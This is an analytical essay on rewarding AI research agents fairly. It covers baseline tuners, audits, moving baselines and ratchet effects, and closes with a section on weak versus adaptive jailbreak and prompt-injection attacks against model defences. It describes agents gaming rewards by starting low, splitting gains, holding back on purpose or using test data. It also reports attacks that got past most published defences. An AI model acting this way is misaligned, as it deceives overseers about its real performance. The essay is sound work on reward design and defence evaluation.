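If the tuner moves first, the baseline is much like a frozen one, and the agent can earn reward from whatever the tuner missed. A tuner that moves last can read the agent's program and copy its ordinary improvements, such as a better learning-rate schedule, into the baseline. More of the remaining margin then comes from the agent's new idea.

But a tuner that works after the agent has finished could also copy the agent's new idea into the baseline. A real discovery would then earn almost no reward, and the agent might learn in training to avoid discoveries or to write code that is hard to follow.

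A rule that the tuner may change only hyperparameters would exclude stronger known alternatives, like the exact solver for the power-grid task. It also might not keep the baseline separate from the new method, because changing a hyperparameter can turn one method into another. In AdEMAMix, for example, a single setting controls how much the added memory of past gradients counts, so a tuner allowed to change that setting could start from AdamW and end up with AdEMAMix.

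A more workable rule might require the agent to name its new component and supply a switch that removes it. With the switch off, the tuner could use any other improvement in the agent's code and any method published before the agent's proposal. The tuner should also be allowed to start from the baseline's original code, in case the agent's program works badly without the new component. Someone would still have to judge whether the component is new and whether the tuner has rebuilt it under another name.

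The order could then be tuner, agent, tuner. The agent would start from a well-tuned baseline instead of repeating the search, and the tuner would get a last turn to apply the agent's ordinary improvements to the baseline.

Equal budgets are a reasonable starting point. The agent's budget should include the ideas it tried and dropped, since choosing the best of many ideas is also a form of tuning. The tuner's budget needs a firm limit, because more trials tend to raise its reward and it has no reason to stop.

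Neither the research agent nor the baseline tuner should have access to the test data. A tuner rewarded for a high score has the same reason to cheat as any other agent rewarded for a raw score, and an inflated baseline would hide real discoveries.

### When the people comparing have no stake

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much the result of a comparison depends on who runs it. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA, and found 19 pairs of methods that researchers had compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in later papers by people who had invented neither.

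The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it. In the later papers it won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, counting ties as half. New methods were therefore better on average, but much less reliably than their inventors reported. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* similarly found, in a survey, that papers introducing new methods often reported them as better and never as worse.

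One reason Buchka and colleagues give is that inventors look for a bug when their own method does badly, but accept a bad result from a rival method. But weak baselines probably don't explain the whole drop. A method that does well by luck is more likely to get published, and that luck won't repeat in later tests. The sample was also small and not systematic, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors.

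A tuner could affect the margin more than the later researchers did, because the tuner would have a reason to favour the old method, while the researchers only lacked a reason to favour the new one.

### Baselines built by Claude Opus 5

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could do the tuner's job. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. Each paper introduced a deep-learning method for a problem such as predicting how well a drug binds to a protein or using recordings of nerve signals to predict how hard a finger presses.

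Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the training data and a description for each task. It had to write one program that finished within 30 minutes on four ordinary processors, with no internet access, graphics processor or pretrained model. The test answers stayed outside its container. Ellington and colleagues ran five independent attempts at each task.

They measured the strength of each baseline as

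(M_auto − M_trivial) / (M_DL − M_trivial),

where M_auto is the score of Claude's baseline, M_DL is the published score of the deep-learning method and M_trivial is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average. A strength of 0 means no better than trivial, and 1 means as good as the published method.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. An agent rewarded for its margin over these baselines would have earned nothing for those 12 methods.

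"Simple" describes the baselines only loosely. The instructions required only a reasonable model. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, the neural-network library.

A strength of 95.5% can also correspond to very different errors, depending on how bad the trivial predictor is. The last column below gives the error at that strength for two of the tasks.

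| Task | Trivial predictor's error | Published method's error | Error at 95.5% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of organic compounds | 1.102 | 0.950 | 0.957 |
| Interaction energies in layered materials | 211.6 | 9.6 | 18.7 |

The baseline would be almost as good as the published method on solubility, but its error on layered materials would be nearly twice the published method's. The strength figure doesn't show this difference, but a margin in the original units would.

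Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Ellington and colleagues left these out of the results. Counting them as 0 would lower the mean to 79.6% and leave the median unchanged. A margin reward can't treat a failed baseline as a score of 0, because a bug in the tuner's code would then give the research agent a huge margin. The designer would instead need to repeat failed runs, and every task had at least one success in five attempts.

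The six tasks with a median strength below one half all gave Claude raw inputs, such as DNA sequences or atom positions, instead of a table of measurements. But baselines for some other tasks with raw inputs matched the published method or came close, so the type of input can't be the whole explanation. The ban on pretrained models and graphics processors may have weakened the baselines most on tasks like these, and a tuner with the same resources as the research agent might do better.

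For at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the task description included the published score that Claude had to match. The score doesn't reveal the test answers, and an audit found no program in the main experiment that used it. Claude may also have learned about the papers or their data in training, which the audit couldn't detect.

Ellington and colleagues also tried giving Claude more time on nine tasks, four of them from the main set.

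| Arrangement | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One attempt, 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five attempts, chosen by validation score | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Revision for five hours | 0.96 |

None of the gains over a single short attempt was statistically significant (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.16). Nine tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain, and Claude could see published scores in the three longer arrangements but not in the other two. Still, the experiment suggests that a short attempt achieves most of what a long one does.

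Another test on nine tasks varied how much the tuner knew about the new method. Median strength was 0.88 when Claude had the full paper, 0.83 with only the abstract and 0.82 with neither, and these differences were not significant. A tuner can therefore probably build a good baseline without reading about the new method.

The separate party needs the rules of the task. For the finger-force task, the usual description specifies a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Median strength was 1.01 with that description and 0.15 without it, even though Claude had the full paper.

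The study's main weakness is that it compares newly run baselines with published scores, as the re-evaluations of recommender systems did. Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the deep-learning methods, and for 13 tasks they compared a baseline's score on one split of the data with a single published figure for several splits. They also did not reward Claude for a strong baseline, so the results provide little evidence about what a tuner would learn from such a reward.

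### A competition in which everyone tunes their own method

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, uses competition so that researchers don't control the baselines for their own methods. Dahl and colleagues designed it because researchers who propose a training algorithm usually do control the baselines, an arrangement the paper calls a conflict of interest. They add that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to give the most impressive results. Each entrant in a competition tries to make their own method work, and that method then serves as a baseline for the others. The Netflix Prize had a similar effect on matrix factorisation.

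Entrants compete on fixed workloads, each with a dataset, a model and a target score. The algorithm that reaches the targets fastest on the same hardware wins. Entrants can change how the weights update and the order of the training data, but not the model.

To set the original targets, Dahl and colleagues ran 200 trials for each of four standard optimizers on every workload. They reran the best setting 20 times and used the median result. An entrant therefore has to match a well-tuned standard method.

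There are two sets of tuning rules.

- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies one range of hyperparameters for all workloads, and the organisers draw the settings. The original design allowed 20 trials per workload, but the first competition allowed five. The organisers repeat the search five times and take the median of the best times.
- **Self-tuning.** The entrant gets no outside tuning. The algorithm must use the same settings everywhere or adjust them during the run, and any time it spends on this counts.

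*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the first competition. Five of the ten entries with external tuning beat the organisers' baseline, a tuned version of NAdamW. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, was about 28% faster on average. Only one of the five self-tuning entries, Schedule-Free AdamW, beat its baseline, and it was about 8% faster.

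These gains are modest in a field where papers had claimed to double training speed. They are also approximate, because the calculation counts a missed target as reached just after the time limit.

Kasimbeg and colleagues reported the latest round in September 2026, with 13 self-tuning entries and nine workloads. An entry that was fastest on every workload would score 1. The last column gives each entry's place when the targets are 10% easier.

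| Place | Entry | Score | Place with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, new version | 0.568 | 3 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix in name, AdamW in effect | 0.519 | 7 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW, old version | 0.467 | 5 |
| 4 | NAdamW, the first competition's baseline | 0.451 | 8 |
| 6 | Muon | 0.423 | 4 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix with its memory working | 0.246 | 2 |

The old baseline still beat nine of the other 12 entries. All three that beat it were forms of AdamW.

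The new version of Schedule-Free AdamW fixed a mismatch that had spoiled its results on some image and speech models. Its developers had a reason to find that fault, but a rival using the method as a baseline would not have. Members of the working group that runs the benchmark wrote some of the other entries, though, and they may not have tried as hard as a method's inventor would.

AdEMAMix reached the fixed targets on only three workloads but reached the easier targets on seven, so the fixed targets did not show most of what it could do.

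### Auditing some of the comparisons

A cheaper arrangement is to let the agent run its own baseline and have the tuner check a random sample. Suppose that neglecting the baseline gains the agent g points if nobody checks, and costs it k times g if an audit catches it. With an audit probability of p, the expected gain is

(1 − p)g − pkg,

which is negative when p is greater than 1/(1 + k).

If k is 4, the agent loses on average by neglecting the baseline once the tuner audits more than one comparison in five. In the earlier example, an agent that leaves the baseline at 70 instead of 73.5 gains 3.5 points if it isn't caught and loses 14 if it is. At an audit rate of 20%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 2.8 points.

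The formula assumes that an audit always catches neglect. If audits catch only a share d of cases, the audit rate has to exceed 1/(d(1 + k)). With k = 4, the rate has to exceed 40% if audits catch half the cases. If they catch a fifth or less, even auditing everything won't make neglect unprofitable.

False alarms make things worse, because the agent gains less from being honest. If audits also penalise a share f of honest comparisons by kg, the rate has to exceed

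1 / (d(1 + k) − fk).

With k = 4, an auditor that catches 80% of weak baselines and wrongly flags 30% of honest comparisons would have to check 36% of all comparisons. The 30% is the false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues found for a language model reading code and logs, although they didn't test the model on weak baselines.

A tuner that reruns the baseline should detect neglect more reliably than a reader can, because it measures how many points are missing. The tuner should use the same budget that the rules require of the agent. If an honest agent ran 50 trials and the tuner ran 100, the tuner's baseline would be about half a point better on average, and the agent would lose about 2 points at k = 4.

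The formula also assumes that training responds to the average reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks large penalties. In a group of four attempts, for example, two might neglect the baseline and gain 1 point each, while the two honest ones gain 0. Without an audit, the two neglectful attempts each get an advantage of +1. If an audit catches one of them, the rewards are −4, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are −1.69, +0.91, +0.39 and +0.39. The caught attempt's penalty is four times the uncaught attempt's gain, but its advantage is less than twice as large in magnitude.

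Averaged over the possible audits, GRPO would keep reinforcing neglect in this group until the audit rate reached about 41%, even if every audit were perfect. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the threshold would return to 20%.

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, found that much rarer audits could work, at least in a simulation. They modelled 100 laboratories, in which new laboratories were most likely to copy the habits of the most productive ones. Without audits, the laboratories cut their effort to the minimum in nearly every run, and false findings multiplied. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented this in 71% of runs, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

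In the formula, a rate of 1.94% would be enough only if k were above about 50. The simulated penalty was severe, since an audit closed any laboratory whose rate of false findings was in the worst third. But most of the benefit came from assuming that audits also made related laboratories work harder. In the main version, the auditors knew each laboratory's errors perfectly, though adding random errors of up to about 20% made little difference. Research agents might not respond like the simulated laboratories, so the result is weak support for auditing only 2% of their comparisons.

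### Cost, shared blind spots and overfitting

Fair comparisons can require a lot of compute. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. By contrast, each of Claude's baselines in the main experiment needed at most half an hour on four ordinary processors. If 64 attempts at one problem share a baseline, and the tuner gets the same budget as one attempt, tuning adds less than 2% to the compute used. The extra compute is a serious objection mainly when each attempt needs its own baseline, and audits are most useful in those cases.

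A harder problem arises if the same model plays both parts. Suppose the designer adds the two rewards together and trains one set of weights on the total. The baseline then cancels out:

S(method) − S(baseline) + S(baseline) = S(method).

The model would have no incentive to either weaken or strengthen the baseline. The designer should therefore score the two roles separately and compare the tuner's attempts only with other tuning attempts. This also removes the main motive for collusion, since a tuner that deliberately leaves the baseline weak lowers its own reward.

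Separate rewards don't help when both parties have the same blind spots. If neither knows of an exact solver, the agent can earn a large margin for a method worse than that solver. Running more copies of the same tuner may not help much, because they tend to produce similar results. In Ellington and colleagues' main experiment, the best and worst of the repeated baselines for the same task typically differed in strength by only 0.10. A tuner built on a different model, or one with access to a public leaderboard, would be more likely to find what the agent's model misses. Ellington and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show how much different models miss the same things.

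The tuner may also overfit. In the same experiment, 153 attempts reported a validation score, and in 102 of them it was better than the test score. If the tuner's reward used validation scores, the baseline would look better than it is, and the agent would lose credit for part of its real improvement. The designer should therefore reward both the tuner and the agent based on hidden test scores.

A hidden test from the same dataset won't reveal that a baseline works only on that dataset. In the first AlgoPerf competition, the organisers addressed this by changing details of the models, such as the activation function, and choosing the variants at random after submissions had closed. An entry that failed on a variant, or was more than four times slower than the fastest entry, lost its credit for the original workload. Six of the ten entries with external tuning lost credit for a workload this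 way, as did the organisers' own baseline. A designer could apply the same rule to both the agent's method and the tuner's baseline.

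## What if the baseline is the agent's own best result so far?

With a moving baseline, the agent has to beat its own best result so far, and each new best becomes the next baseline. Nobody has to run or tune a second method. However, an agent that controls its own starting point can earn more reward by starting badly, and improving on its own earlier work doesn't mean it has caught up with existing methods.

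### The rewards add up to the total gain

Suppose a run consists of several attempts at one problem. Let B_0 be the starting score and B_t the best score after t attempts. Attempt t earns

r_t = B_t − B_{t−1},

which is 0 if the attempt doesn't set a new best. Adding up the rewards cancels every best score between the first and the last, so

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = B_T − B_0.

An agent that starts at 85 and then scores 87, 86 and 90 earns 2, 0 and 3, a total of 5. It would also have earned 5 by going straight to 90.

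If every run starts from the same B_0, a run's total reward is its margin over a frozen baseline, given in parts as the run improves. It includes the same slack, and GRPO would make the same update if it rewarded only each run's best score.

Splitting the reward across steps is useful when the training algorithm credits individual steps, because it shows which steps helped. *ML-Agent* (2025) trains an agent for machine-learning engineering this way. The reward for a successful edit is the change in score divided by the gap between the initial score and the best human score, and the reward for an error is −1. Apart from the error penalties, these rewards add up to the normalised score of the final program.

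*ML-Agent* compares each program with the previous one, not with the best so far. An edit that lowers the score from 85 to 80 therefore loses 5 points, and an edit that restores it earns 5. If the designer removed the negative rewards, the agent could earn 5 points repeatedly by breaking and repairing its program. A baseline set at the best score so far prevents this, because returning to 85 earns nothing.

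### Starting low

If the agent's first attempt sets B_0, the agent again controls both scores in the comparison. An agent that can reach 90 earns 5 if it starts honestly at 85 and 20 if it starts at 70. A run that goes from 70 to only 88 still earns 18, so GRPO would reinforce it over a run that goes from 85 to 90.

The table compares four ways of setting the start for an agent that finishes at 90.

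| Starting score | Total if the first attempt scores 85 | Total if it scores 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first attempt | 5 | 20 |
| 85, measured by the designer | 5 | 5 |
| 75, measured by the designer | 15 | 15 |
| The designer's 75 or the first attempt, whichever is higher | 5 | 15 |

When the designer measures the starting score and the first attempt can earn reward like any other, the agent gains nothing by scoring low on its first attempt. This holds even if the designer's score is too low, although the total reward then includes slack. In the last row, the first attempt can raise the baseline but can't earn reward, so the agent still gains by starting low unless the designer's score is at least as high as an honest first attempt.

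In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to draw a box around part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. The model gave a first answer, criticised it, and then gave a final answer. Each answer's score was the overlap between its box and the correct one. When the model earned a bonus for improving on its first answer, its first-answer scores rose for a while, then collapsed towards zero as it learned to start low.

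The collapse did not happen with the full reward, which used the rule in the last row of the table. Under that rule, the final answer had to beat both the first answer and the score of SAM3, an image model that Mehrab and colleagues ran on the training images beforehand. The full reward also gave separate credit for good first answers. Mehrab and colleagues describe the failed version as a test of both safeguards. It may therefore have lacked both, so the result doesn't show how much the outside baseline contributed.

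Another solution is to use earlier attempts recorded in advance. *COBALT* (2026) does this to train models to improve programs over several turns. Part of the reward is the change in the share of tests passed relative to the best earlier program in the prompt. The model can't lower that program's score, because the program was written before the model starts. The change also has a weight of only 0.1, so a baseline 20 percentage points lower would add only 0.02 to the reward.

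### Splitting one advance into several

Splitting an advance into smaller steps doesn't change the total when the reward is proportional to the gain, but it increases the total when every improvement earns a fixed bonus. With a bonus of 1, going from 85 to 90 earns 1 in a single jump, 5 in steps of one point, and 50 in steps of a tenth of a point. An agent that found the whole improvement at once would therefore earn more by reporting it gradually.

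The designer can require each new best to be at least, say, one point higher than the last, so that the agent can collect at most five bonuses between 85 and 90. The agent would still earn more from five small steps than from one large one, and real gains of less than a point would earn nothing until they added up to a full point.

Rewarding percentage reductions causes a less obvious version of the problem. Cutting a program's running time from 40 minutes to 10 in one step is a 75% reduction, but going from 40 to 20 and then to 10 is two 50% reductions, which add up to 100%. Rewarding the logarithm of the speed-up avoids this, because two twofold speed-ups earn the same total as one fourfold speed-up.

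### Discounting

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a gain of 5 points is worth 5 on the first attempt but only 1.9 on the tenth. An agent with time for only one project would then choose a quick 3-point gain from tuning over a new method that gained 5 points on the tenth attempt.

Even with discounting, an agent that sets its own starting score can gain by setting it low, because the first improvement can come on the next attempt. But if the designer sets the starting score, discounting reduces the agent's reward for delaying an improvement. From a starting score of 70, an agent that scores 85 and then 90 earns 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 19.5, while an agent that scores 70 and then 90 earns 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

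*MaxCode* (2026), a method for making programs faster, discounts each result according to how many revisions it took and keeps the highest discounted value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per revision, a program that is twice as fast after one revision counts as 1.8. A later program that is 2.1 times as fast after three revisions counts as about 1.5, so it doesn't replace the first even though it is faster.

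Heavy discounting can still work well. *Kevin* compared several ways of crediting a series of attempts at a GPU kernel. Crediting each attempt with only its own score gave no reward to poor early kernels that led to good later ones. The best results over eight turns came from crediting each attempt with the discounted sum of its own and later scores, with γ = 0.4. That version had weaker first attempts than some others, but it rewarded the kernels' scores rather than their improvement, so it gave no incentive to start badly.

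### A bar that carries over to the next task

Suppose an agent can score 90 on each of six similar tasks, and the bar for the first is 85. The designer uses the agent's first result as the bar for the other five. If the agent scores 90 on the first task, it earns 5 there and nothing afterwards. If it holds back and scores 85 on the first task, it earns nothing there but 5 on each of the others, for a total of 25.

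Economists call this the ratchet effect, and first studied it in Soviet planning. A factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, which gave the manager less reason to try hard (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager as weighing a higher reward now against harder targets later.

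*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; published as a journal article in 1985) added that planners usually don't commit in advance to how they will revise targets. In its model, a planner doesn't know whether a factory is productive, sees its output in the first period, and then sets new terms. A productive factory earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide what it can do. To find out whether the factory is productive, the planner may have to offer first-period terms that would be too generous if there were only one period.

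People respond to this incentive in experiments. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition. A research agent can't leave for another employer, so this remedy doesn't carry over directly. But by writing a rule into the training program, the designer can commit to it in a way that planners often couldn't. Setting each task's bar separately, without using the agent's earlier results, removes the incentive.

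The incentive to hold back is weaker if the bar rises to the agent's latest best after every task. Rewards then add up across tasks as they do within one, so an agent that goes from 85 to 90 earns 5 in total whether it does so on the first task or the sixth. Neither holding back nor doing well early increases the total, so any penalty for computing time would make waiting the better choice. A fixed bonus for beating the bar would again reward the agent for spreading its improvement over several tasks.

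Training would reinforce holding back only if the algorithm credits actions on one task with rewards from later tasks. GRPO normally treats each run separately, so it wouldn't do this unless the designer joined several tasks into one run. A capable model might also hold back because it infers that a good result will raise its future baseline, but this is speculative.

### When improvement rewards are harmless

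A theorem from 1999 explains why some of these variants change what the agent should do and others don't. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that designers add to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor that already applies to the task's rewards. The theorem states that the best behaviour with the extra reward is the same as without it. For any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best behaviour. If the task has an end, the potential there has to be 0.

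Improvement rewards can meet these conditions. Suppose the designer wants a high final score, so the original reward is B_T at the end and zero before that, with no discounting. Let the potential be the best score so far during the run and 0 once it is over. Each attempt before the last then earns B_t − B_{t−1}. The last attempt earns B_T from the original reward and loses B_{T−1} from the change in potential, so it also earns its improvement, B_T − B_{T−1}. The same behaviour is therefore optimal whether the designer rewards improvement or the final score.

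This holds only if B_0 is fixed before the agent acts, so that the agent can't change the amount subtracted. If the first attempt sets B_0 without earning anything, the agent can increase its total by starting low. A fixed bonus fails because it isn't a difference between two potentials. A bar that carries over from one task to several others also fails, because the designer subtracts it several times but credits it only once.

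Discounted improvements don't satisfy the theorem either. With γ = 0.9, the theorem requires an extra reward of 0.9 × B_t − B_{t−1}, so an agent whose best score stayed at 90 would have to receive −9 on every attempt. An ordinary improvement reward gives that agent 0, and so favours early gains.

The theorem is about the best possible behaviour, which a real training run may not find. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* calls its bonus for improving on the first answer reward shaping, but the bonus doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because the first answer earns no matching credit. Even so, the model got 60.0% of first attempts right on a mathematics test, the same as without the bonus, and the bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%. The method also penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which may have protected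 the first answers.

### Keeping whatever works

Research agents already use moving baselines to search for better programs. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks its error on validation data. The agent keeps the change if the error falls and discards it otherwise. It runs about 100 of these experiments a night. Karpathy supplies the starting program, and the instructions forbid changes to the file that contains the evaluation.

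According to Fortune (2026), a two-day run of 700 experiments produced 20 improvements. Together they made a larger model train 11% faster.

A loop like this also keeps some changes by luck. Suppose none of 100 changes had any effect and scores varied only at random. The first new score would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the second a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the loop would keep about four changes. In 700 experiments it would keep about six. Karpathy's run kept more than that, and the changes also helped a larger model, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Rerunning the starting and final programs with new random seeds would give a fairer estimate of the improvement.

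*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole history of a search. It explores a tree of programs for machine-learning tasks and scores each one by

(M − M_min) / (M_max − M_min),

where M is the program's result and M_min and M_max are the worst and best results so far. It then lowers the score of programs that take long to run. If the best result hasn't improved for a set number of working programs, the search can draft a new one from scratch.

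On this scale the best program always gets 1, however poor it is. The worst result also affects every score in between. If three programs have results of 70, 85 and 90, the one with 85 scores 0.75. Adding a fourth program with a result of 10 raises that score to 0.94.

In a search, a deliberately bad program only wastes the agent's time, because the score is used only to decide which program to work on next. In training, the same score would reward bad programs for making the others look better. This difference disappears if the designer later trains the model on the improvements that a search kept, because the score then helps determine what the model learns.

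### Paying for a result that stays good

A reward based only on improvement gives nothing to an agent that is already right and stays right. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, encountered this problem in a system where several language models answer the same question. In each round, every model reads one other model's answer and revises its own. A small algorithm learns whose answer each model should read, while the language models' weights stay fixed.

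If the algorithm's reward were only the change in score, consulting a model that preserved a correct answer would earn the same as consulting one that left a wrong answer wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore averaged the improvement and the new score:

½[(s_t − s_{t−1}) + s_t] = s_t − ½s_{t−1}.

| Before | After | Pure improvement | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 |
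| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 |

The blend reduces the advantage of a bad start but doesn't remove it. Over five rounds, a model that was right from the beginning earns 2.5, while one that gives a wrong first answer and is then right in all five rounds earns 3. This does no harm in Choi and colleagues' system, because the models give their first answers before the algorithm chooses any model to consult. A research agent trained on the same reward could choose its own first result, so the designer would still have to measure the starting result.

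In a related case, *ReflexiCoder* (2026) trains models to correct their own code, using a reward that penalises a lack of progress unless the code's quality has already reached the maximum. Without that exception, the reward would encourage a model to keep changing a perfect program. Most research problems have no known maximum, so a designer can't easily copy this rule.

### Better than before, but worse than a simple method

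An agent can beat its own best result many times and still finish behind a simple method that was available from the start. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 15 medical prediction tasks, such as estimating a patient's risk of dying. The agents had 12 hours for each task and revised their models using their own validation scores. The simple baselines were mostly standard gradient-boosted trees, plus small neural networks for survival data, all with fixed settings. The scores below run from 0 for an uninformative prediction to 1 for a perfect one.

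| System | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with the *autoresearch* instructions | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 |
| Simple baselines | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 |

Two of the four agents scored below the simple baselines on average. AIDE's shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. AI Scientist v2 fell short mostly because of runs that produced no valid predictions, and without those it would have scored 0.467. All the agents used the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8 Flash, so stronger models might do better. The *autoresearch* instructions made almost no difference to Codex's average score.

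The two agents that beat the baselines had about three times the calibration error of the simple baselines. Calibration error measures how far predicted risks are from the observed rates. The agents had been improving a different score, which mostly measured whether they ranked patients correctly. A moving baseline tracks progress only on the score that the designer chose.

Setting the starting baseline at the score of a well-tuned outside method would solve the first problem, because the agent would get no reward until it beat that method. But rewards would be much rarer, as they are with any strong frozen baseline. A designer who wants to reward early progress can keep the low starting baseline for training and compare the final result with the outside method separately.

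## Is a weak attack the same mistake in safety research?

Testing a defence with a weak attack is much the same mistake as comparing a method with a weak baseline, but it is harder to fix. A defence is anything meant to stop people from misusing or tricking a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past it, so a weak attack makes the defence look good.

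A baseline tuned to 73.5 keeps that score whatever method the agent invents, but an attack has no fixed strength, because its success rate depends on the defence. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran three published jailbreak attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and on a version of it with extra safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

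| Attack | Ordinary model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The safety training made the model a good deal more resistant to PAIR but much easier to break with GCG. The strongest attack was PAIR on the ordinary model and JailBroken on the safety-trained one.

An attack is adaptive if its designer takes the defence into account. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks chosen with and without regard to the defence, at equal budgets. On Google's Gemma 3, the risk remaining after the defence was 0.87 when the attacks were chosen adaptively and 0.57 when they were not. On Qwen 3.8 it was about 0.04 either way, so adapting the attack does not always make a difference.

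### Two rounds of broken image defences

Most of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. All nine papers had argued that their defences withstood attackers who knew how the defences worked.

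Seven of the nine defences relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, the signal that guides an attack towards a harmful change. The usual attacks therefore failed to find harmful changes that still existed. New attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partly. When each defence was tested on its own, the six classified between 0% and 9% of the altered images correctly, and the seventh 55%.

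The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One still classified 47% of inputs correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute its original claims. They had tested nearly every defence at the conference that claimed this kind of security without a mathematical proof, so seven out of nine is a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for such defences that year.

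They also listed signs of a faulty attack. For example, an attack allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack needs fixing. This check is like submitting a frozen baseline unchanged to confirm that it gets no reward.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they re-tested 13 recent defences, they got past every one, and most of the defended classifiers did no better than a baseline model.

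The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known tools, so a lack of skill was probably not the main obstacle. The researchers had little reason to look for a bug when an attack on their own defence failed, just as people who invent a method have little reason to look for one when a rival's method does badly.

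Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result of 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field. But it does mean that the word "adaptive" in a paper is weak evidence of a strong test, much like a statement that the researchers tuned their baseline.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of language-model defences had become worse than tests of image defences were a decade earlier. Many papers used a fixed list of old attack prompts or a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email).

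The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that change how the prompt presents trusted text, the success rate rose from about 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with the new ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

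An automated search for attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full information. Most of its success therefore came from search effort rather than knowledge of the defence.

The 12 results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmarks from its own paper. They also set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

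### Safeguards that wear off with more training

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove its safety training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model even after further training. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of training.

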